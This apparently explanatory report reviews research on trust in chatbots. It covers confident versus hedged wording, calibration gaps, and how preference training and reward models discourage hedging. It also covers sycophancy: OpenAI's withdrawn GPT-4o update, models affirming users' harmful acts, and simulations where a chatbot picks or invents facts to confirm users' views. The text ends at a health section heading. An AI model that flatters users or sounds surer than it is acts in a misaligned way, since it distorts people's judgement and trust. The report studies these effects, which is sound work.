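The logs differ in how their conversations were collected. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to post, and they may pick striking ones, such as arguments in which they caught the chatbot in a mistake. This could raise the rate of questioning. WildChat users knew that researchers would see what they typed. Anthropic's main samples come from ordinary use, so they should represent Claude's users better, but outsiders can't examine those conversations as they can the ones in ShareChat and WildChat.

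Anthropic also has an interest in making its product look good. But it published the unflattering result about ratings, the researchers released their classification prompts, and two of the four authors work elsewhere. *Who's in Charge?* is also in the programme of ICML 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. These studies all use language models to label what people did, so their comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than their exact rates.

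Even so, logs record behaviour that experiments tend to change. Jones and colleagues warned participants that the adviser might be wrong and made them discuss questions they hadn't chosen. In the logs, people ask about their own problems, without a researcher's warning, and can leave whenever they like. Logs can also reveal rare behaviour. An experiment in which 500 people each had one conversation would have only about a 12% chance of capturing even one case of something that happens once in 3,900 conversations.

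In experiments, researchers know which answers are wrong and can change one feature of an answer at a time. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned chatbots more often after answers with links, but only an experiment that adds or removes links at random can show whether the links caused this.

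## How does confident wording change what people believe?

People believe a chatbot more when it sounds sure and less when it hedges, so its wording could warn them about unreliable answers. The wording of tested models rarely gave this warning. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the wording reflected little of that information, and people who read the replies could barely tell which answers were right.

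### Reading a model's confidence

Suppose a chatbot is telling an applicant when applications close, and the model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "Monday" 0.4. If the software picks the more likely word, the applicant reads "Applications close Friday", the same sentence they would read if "Friday" had a probability of 0.99.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) read these probabilities directly. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and scaled them to add up to one. If C was highest at 0.46, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. Short written answers have no letters to compare, and a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false,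 and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The researchers then asked 301 US adults to estimate the likelihood that a chatbot's answers were correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not the model's confidence in them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

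To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers by how confident the model or the reader was, compared average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the differences. An error of 0.10 means confidence was off by about ten percentage points on average. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's and the readers' calibration errors, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their discrimination scores.

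| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers of the usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers of the usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

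With the models' usual explanations, readers did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, the newest of the three models. But GPT-4o mini had the largest discrimination gap, at 0.19. Its readers trusted it about the right amount overall but had trouble telling which answers were right. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at this than those who didn't.

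The calibration errors may be larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions from across all levels of model confidence, so they included an unusual number of hard ones. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have looked overconfident here, even though that estimate was accurate for trivia in general. This is less of a concern for the discrimination scores, which don't depend on the overall level of trust.

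### Longer explanations and matched wording

Instead of the usual explanations, the researchers showed some participants versions that the models had rewritten to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each at three lengths. For all three models, readers' confidence rose with each step up in certainty. The opening phrases may not explain the whole effect, because the researchers also told the models to explain why they were unsure, and this sometimes changed the reasoning. One unsure explanation of a physics problem ended with a different answer.

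Longer explanations also made readers more confident. Readers trusted answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and they trusted a bare nine-word statement of the answer least. But long explanations raised their trust in right and wrong answers alike, and readers were no better at telling the two apart (0.54) than when they saw bare statements (0.57). Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality, as they may also do with fluent prose.

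To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers reanalyzed only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Matching the wording closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap (see the "matched wording" rows in the table).

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. However, the average across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, compared with 0.589 for the usual explanations. A larger limitation is that no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

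Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. In these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. People who know that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find the right one. An applicant who reads "I'm not sure, but I think Friday" has a reason to phone the agency and ask about the deadline, but participants had no similar way to check.

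### Why chatbots seldom hedged

Language models can express doubt when asked. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a language model write 50 versions of the same answer, ranging from highly confident to a refusal to reply. But models rarely hedged unless asked. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Meta's LLaMA 2. With no special instructions, the models expressed certainty or doubt in at most 5% of their answers.

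When researchers asked the models for their reasoning or level of certainty, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. On average, 47% of the confident answers and 68% of the hedged ones were wrong. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but a reader who believed every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time.

People also treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw difficult questions about national capitals with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and about as often when it was plain ("The answer is..."). When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. The models mostly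 produced plain statements.

Other groups of 25 played a version with 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. When the AI sounded sure only if it was right and hedged only if it was wrong, players chose correctly 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy perfectly after that, but players chose correctly in only 86% of those later rounds. A third group saw five hedged right answers early on and recovered to choose correctly 98% of the time. The groups were small, but the results suggest that false confidence does more lasting damage than needless doubt. Most chatbot users seldom get such feedback, so they would also find it harder to recover.

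Zhou and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to preference training, in which people choose the better of two replies. Developers train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Among the GPT and LLaMA 2 models they compared, versions from before this training expressed doubt more often than certainty, while versions from after it expressed certainty more often.

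The researchers also tested an open-source reward model. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The openings were scored without answers attached, so wrong answers don't explain the low scores for hedging.

The human choices used to train this reward model were much more balanced. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected replies, so people did not favour bold claims. Their mild preference against hedges was perhaps reasonable, since hedged replies may also have been vaguer or less accurate. The reward model seems to have turned this weak preference into a strong penalty.

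Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause of overconfident explanations. A model generates each token to fit the text before it, so once it has written "The answer is Friday", the most likely continuation is an argument for Friday. This could happen even without preference training, and both causes may contribute.

### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how hedges affect what people do with an answer. They asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups saw answers collected in July 2023 from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search tool, and half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's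 not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, regardless of whether they were right. The text after the opening was identical, so this experiment isolates the hedge better than Steyvers and colleagues' did.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
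| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to less overreliance on the AI, though people still followed many of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges seemed to have similar but weaker effects, but those could be due to chance.

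Kim and colleagues' study is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, because the two hedged groups did not differ reliably in agreement or accuracy. When the researchers compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

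Random hedges made people more accurate even though they gave no clue about which answers were wrong, perhaps because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. They were about equally accurate on both, so the hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers.

Checking helped because this AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, while people without it, who nearly always searched for themselves, were right 74.2% of the time. Almost anything that made people rely less on the AI would have improved their answers. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same hedges might have led people to abandon it for a less accurate source.

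People were also least willing to use the system with first-person hedges, although they answered more accurately with it than with the unhedged one. A company that judged its chatbot by how much people liked using it would have a reason to remove those hedges.

### When a hedge tells users something

A hedge is informative only if the chatbot hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose three chatbots each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong, but hedge differently.

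| Chatbot's policy | Answers hedged | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge everything | 100 | 20% | – |
| Hedge half the answers at random | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Hedge 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 14 of the 80 right ones | 30 | 53% | 6% |

A user with time to check 30 answers would find 16 of the 20 errors by checking the ones that the last chatbot hedged. With the chatbot that hedges everything, the user would have to pick 30 answers at random and would find about six errors.

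The same point follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds:

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers hedged ÷ share of right answers hedged).

For the last chatbot, the ratio in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.175, or about 4.6, so a hedge raises the odds that an answer is wrong from 1 to 4 (20 wrong to 80 right) to a little over 1 to 1. If a chatbot hedges every answer, the ratio is 1 and a hedge doesn't change the odds. Its users must either check every answer, which leaves little point in asking, or learn to ignore the hedges, even on wrong answers.

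### Hedges in five languages

People may already discount hedges in languages where hedging is common. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Examples in the instructions showed the models how to express certainty or doubt in each answer, so the study doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

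Across the five languages, 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. That is a high rate for phrases like "I am 100% sure", but these answers were still more reliable than GPT-4o's answers overall, about 22% of which were wrong. In French, the smaller Llama model's strong wording was useless as a sign of accuracy, because 62.7% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, almost the same as its overall error rate of 62.8%.

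GPT-4o also followed each language's habits when expressing confidence. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones like "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. To test whether the extra hedging protects Japanese readers from over-reliance, the researchers recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw questions and the openings of answers in both of their languages, and chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up.

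Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. They may have discounted the hedges because hedging is so routine in Japanese that it is a weak sign of doubt. But participants also relied more on strongly worded answers in Japanese (78.9%, compared with 66.3% for English across all the groups), so some of the difference may come from a greater willingness to rely on the AI in Japanese, whatever its wording.

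Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong by the rate at which people relied on strong wording. The resulting risk of following a confident error was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That was true in the experiment, where participants never saw the answers, but real users would spot some of the errors.

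### Making the wording match the model's confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, propose that a reply is faithful if each claim in it sounds as certain as the model is. They measure confidence through consistency, by asking the model the same question 20 more times. If 12 of the 20 replies agree that applications close on Friday and the other eight say Monday, the model's confidence in Friday is 0.6. Another language model then rates how decisive the original wording sounds, from 0 to 1. The score is

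faithfulness = 1 − the average difference between decisiveness and confidence,

where the average covers all the claims in the reply and ignores whether each difference is positive or negative. "Applications close Friday" has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores 0.6. "It's probably Friday" would score 1 if the rater gave it a decisiveness of 0.6. A chatbot also loses points for hedging an answer that it gives every time, so it can't score well by hedging everything.

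To compare models, the researchers weight each level of confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and three other models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, using ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, with GPT-4o mini at 0.45 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.41. With the best of several simple instructions for each set of questions, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. These models were no more faithful than the older ones. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so these scores can't show how faithful current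 chatbots are.

The results are also some evidence against the idea that later training makes wording less honest. The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the raw version, both without special instructions (0.52 versus 0.47) and with them (0.60 versus 0.53). Training may make a model less likely to hedge unprompted but better at doing so when asked.

Liu and colleagues used one language model to write instructions that prompt another to reflect on its confidence and express any doubt in its answer. They report that this improved faithfulness by 61% in the best case. Human judges preferred the resulting replies 83% of the time over replies from a model simply asked to express uncertainty. The method needs no retraining, so a developer could add the instructions to an existing chatbot.

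Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead, because the model may be consistently wrong. If a chatbot learned last year's deadline and says Friday every time, "Applications close Friday" is a faithful reply even if this year's deadline is Monday. Methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy don't necessarily fix this, and they can make wording less faithful. Two of the three that Liu and colleagues tested cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on one set of questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21.

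Wording that expresses a model's confidence also can't be more informative than the confidence itself. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the models were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about three quarters of the time. Readers relying on the models' exact confidence alone would have been no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

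## How does a chatbot's agreement affect trust and judgement?

People trust a chatbot more when it takes their side, and they become more confident that they were right. In experiments, one short conversation was enough to produce both effects. It is reasonable to be reassured when an adviser agrees, because a good adviser's agreement is evidence. But chatbots often agree for reasons that have little to do with who is right.

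### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A chatbot can learn to flatter people even if nobody asks it to, because developers train it to write replies that score highly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that it scores replies using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Suppose many users wrongly believe that applications close on Friday, and they click "thumbs up" more often for "Yes, Friday" than for "No, Monday". Training on those clicks makes "Yes, Friday" more likely. The users don't realise they are rewarding a mistake, because they don't know the real deadline.

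In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, after this kind of training apparently went wrong. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

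The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update because of the users' response. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users like sycophantic answers. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

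An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further and called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). The incident doesn't show how much the ratings mattered, because OpenAI made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

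### Measuring sycophancy

The simplest test of sycophancy is to state a wrong answer and see whether the model agrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews two such studies from 2025. In one, statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. The other found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, but models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

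A user's opinion can be a good reason for a model to reconsider, so changing its answer is not always sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares the change with the one that Bayes' rule would require, given the model's own stated probabilities. If a model raises its probability for a claim from 0.7 to 0.95 after hearing that the user believes it, with no new evidence, *BASIL* counts the jump as sycophancy.

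These tests don't cover advice about personal conduct, which often has no answer to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what they call social sycophancy, affirming a user's actions or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it has contradicted their claim but still validated them. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, on three sets of messages.

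| Messages | Number | How often models affirmed the user's action |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than humans, who did so 39% of the time |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | 47% |

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* interprets it as a chatbot being 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, so a ratio can't be calculated for them, and 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47. On general advice, a difference of 48 points would put the models at about 87%, while a relative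 increase would put them at only 58%.

The human rate is zero because the researchers kept only posts that the community had voted against. The percentages for general advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so it explicitly affirmed only about a tenth of the full set. That is still a lot when the statements include a proposal to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

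Friendliness may be one cause. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

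The training process itself probably didn't cause the errors, because three of the models trained on cold, matter-of-fact rewrites were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model's score on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect. Commercial developers may also reward accuracy while they train for warmth, so the experiment doesn't show that every friendly chatbot is less accurate. But together with Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which a warm style made people more likely to choose wrong answers, it suggests that warmth can both introduce errors and make users more willing to accept them.

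Most of these measurements come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer from them how sycophantic the newest chatbots are. Kelley and Riedl tested nine more recent models on advice, moral judgement and debate (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, 2026). Giving the models information about the user made their replies more emotionally attuned, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they played. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens generally.

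### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit, on the side the community had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

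| Outcome | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
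| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproving ones. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

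Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, as in the label experiments on health advice. But affirmation changed their judgement by about as much whether or not they thought it came from an AI. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement. Affirmation had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

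The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. They compared affirmation with disapproval, so they can't show whether affirmation made people surer of themselves or disapproval made them less sure. The same applies to trust, since people may dislike being told they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but participants often took them as mild approval.

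The live chats are also limited because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the chatbot was correct to affirm them and they had less to apologise for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that affirmation misleads people, provided one accepts Reddit users' verdict on them. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace.

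*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one in which a representative US sample used a chatbot for three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

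Agreement has similar effects on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o: one told to validate their views, one told to challenge them, and one given no special instructions. A comparison group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The other experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics, and GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as models.

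After talking to a validating chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. People also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to the validating chatbot. They saw it as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, and they preferred to talk to the validating one. These results don't show that people became less accurate, because an extreme opinion can be correct.

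The third experiment separated the effects of validation and facts. Some chatbots only agreed or disagreed with the participant, while others also gave facts about the topic. One-sided facts were the main reason people's views became more extreme, and validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. Removing the compliments from a chatbot's replies might therefore make it less pleasant to use without making it much less polarising.

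### Why agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Suppose the grant applicant vaguely remembers that applications close on Friday and is 60% sure. They ask an adviser, who agrees. If this adviser agrees with people 90% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, Bayes' rule gives the applicant's new level of belief:

(0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.54 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.87.

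Now suppose the adviser is a sycophantic chatbot that agrees with people 95% of the time when they are right and 90% of the time when they are wrong:

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.61.

The chatbot's agreement is almost no evidence, because it would probably have agreed anyway. An applicant who gives its agreement the same weight as the first adviser's will be 87% sure when they should be 61% sure, even though their arithmetic is correct. The error grows if they ask again and count each agreement as new evidence.

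| Times the chatbot has agreed | Belief of an applicant who mistakes it for the first adviser | Belief the agreement justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 87% | 61% |
| 2 | 97% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 64% |

Even the last column overstates the value of repeated agreement, because it is calculated as if each agreement were independent of the others. A chatbot that has already agreed with the applicant will probably agree again for the same reason.

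The chatbot is also less likely to warn the applicant of a mistake. If the applicant is wrong, the first adviser objects 80% of the time and the chatbot only 10%. An objection from the chatbot should lower the applicant's confidence from 60% to 43%, but it objects in only 7% of such conversations.

In principle, a user could detect a sycophantic chatbot by how often it agrees. With someone who is right 60% of the time, the first adviser agrees in 62% of cases and the chatbot in 93%. But people who think they are nearly always right expect nearly constant agreement, so the chatbot won't seem suspicious to them.

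### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A chatbot can also support a user's view by selecting evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths model a user who has seen some data and is considering several explanations. The user picks one, with a probability equal to their belief in it, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot replies with examples drawn from the world, and over time the user becomes certain of the true explanation, if it is among those they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples of what the user would expect to see if their explanation were true. The user updates their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, but wrongly assumes that the examples came from the world.

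Batista and Griffiths prove that sycophantic examples make each user who receives them increasingly certain, while the average belief across those users stays the same. Suppose 100 people each think there is a 60% chance that a new diet works. About 60 of them tell a chatbot that it works, the other 40 say that it doesn't, and the chatbot keeps giving each person evidence for what they said. In the end, about 60 are sure that the diet works and 40 are sure that it doesn't. The group has learned nothing about the diet, and this can happen even if nobody in it is biased or careless.

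To test the idea, 557 people tried a version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After guessing, they saw two more sequences from GPT-5.1-Chat and could revise their guess after each. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8, 10, 12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess, or 2, 8, 14 from one instructed to contradict it. Every sequence in these two groups had to fit the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without giving any false examples.

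| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Instructed to praise the user | 11.8% | – |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1-Chat had much the same effect as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and almost none found the rule. Those who saw random even numbers found it five times as often. Their confidence fell sharply, which was reasonable because most of them still had the wrong rule.

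The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. The rule was found by 8.4% of people with the confirming chatbot and 14.1% with the contradicting one, a difference that could be due to chance, although the researchers had predicted it. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. But even if all of those people had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the random group would still have found it.

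It is also unclear whether training on approval caused the ordinary chatbot's behaviour. Batista and Griffiths point out that the chatbot may have treated a user's guess as a request for examples that fit the guess, which would be sensible in many other tasks. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, so people might respond differently when discussing beliefs they care about.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used simulations to try to explain reports, discussed in a later section, of people developing delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Their simulated user starts undecided about a claim. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, choosing it with probability proportional to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth,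 and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, making it up if necessary. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

Each report changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once the reports supporting it outnumber the others by twelve. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of those with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, because the user tends to end up believing whichever side gains an early lead. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misleads users significantly more often than an impartial one.

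Stopping the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the danger but did not remove it. When the user states the false view, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) that at least one of the two true facts supports it, and the chatbot can report that one. Even if the false view were correct, an impartial chatbot would support it only 60% of the time. So as long as the user keeps stating the false view, she sees true facts supporting it slightly more often than she would expect if it were true. Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme fits this explanation.

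Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. This awareness helped a great deal, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, the user still became sure of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot reported only true facts.

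The paper's title makes this result sound worse than it is. A user who starts out undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot behaves can become 99% sure of a falsehood only about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would be too high. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from not knowing that the chatbot is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase in risk matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

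The simulation involved no real people, and its user could not ask a friend, check another source or stop talking. She also started out believing that the false claim was as likely to be true as not, though few people would give an outlandish claim those odds. Starting with a stronger belief in the truth made her less likely to be misled, but sycophancy still raised the risk. Chandra and colleagues estimate that real chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, but they base this on the study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, and in most of those the chatbot did not give up a right answer for a wrong one.

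Real users may also make less use of a warning than the simulated user did. In studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed that a chatbot was sycophantic became more sceptical of it, while others thought its behaviour was acceptable or even desirable.

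## Do people make better health decisions with a chatbot?

Three chatbots working alone named a relevant illness in about 95% of written medical cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in only about a third. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found this gap in an experiment with 1,298 UK adults. The chatbots also made people no better at choosing where to seek care.

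### Naming an illness and choosing where to go

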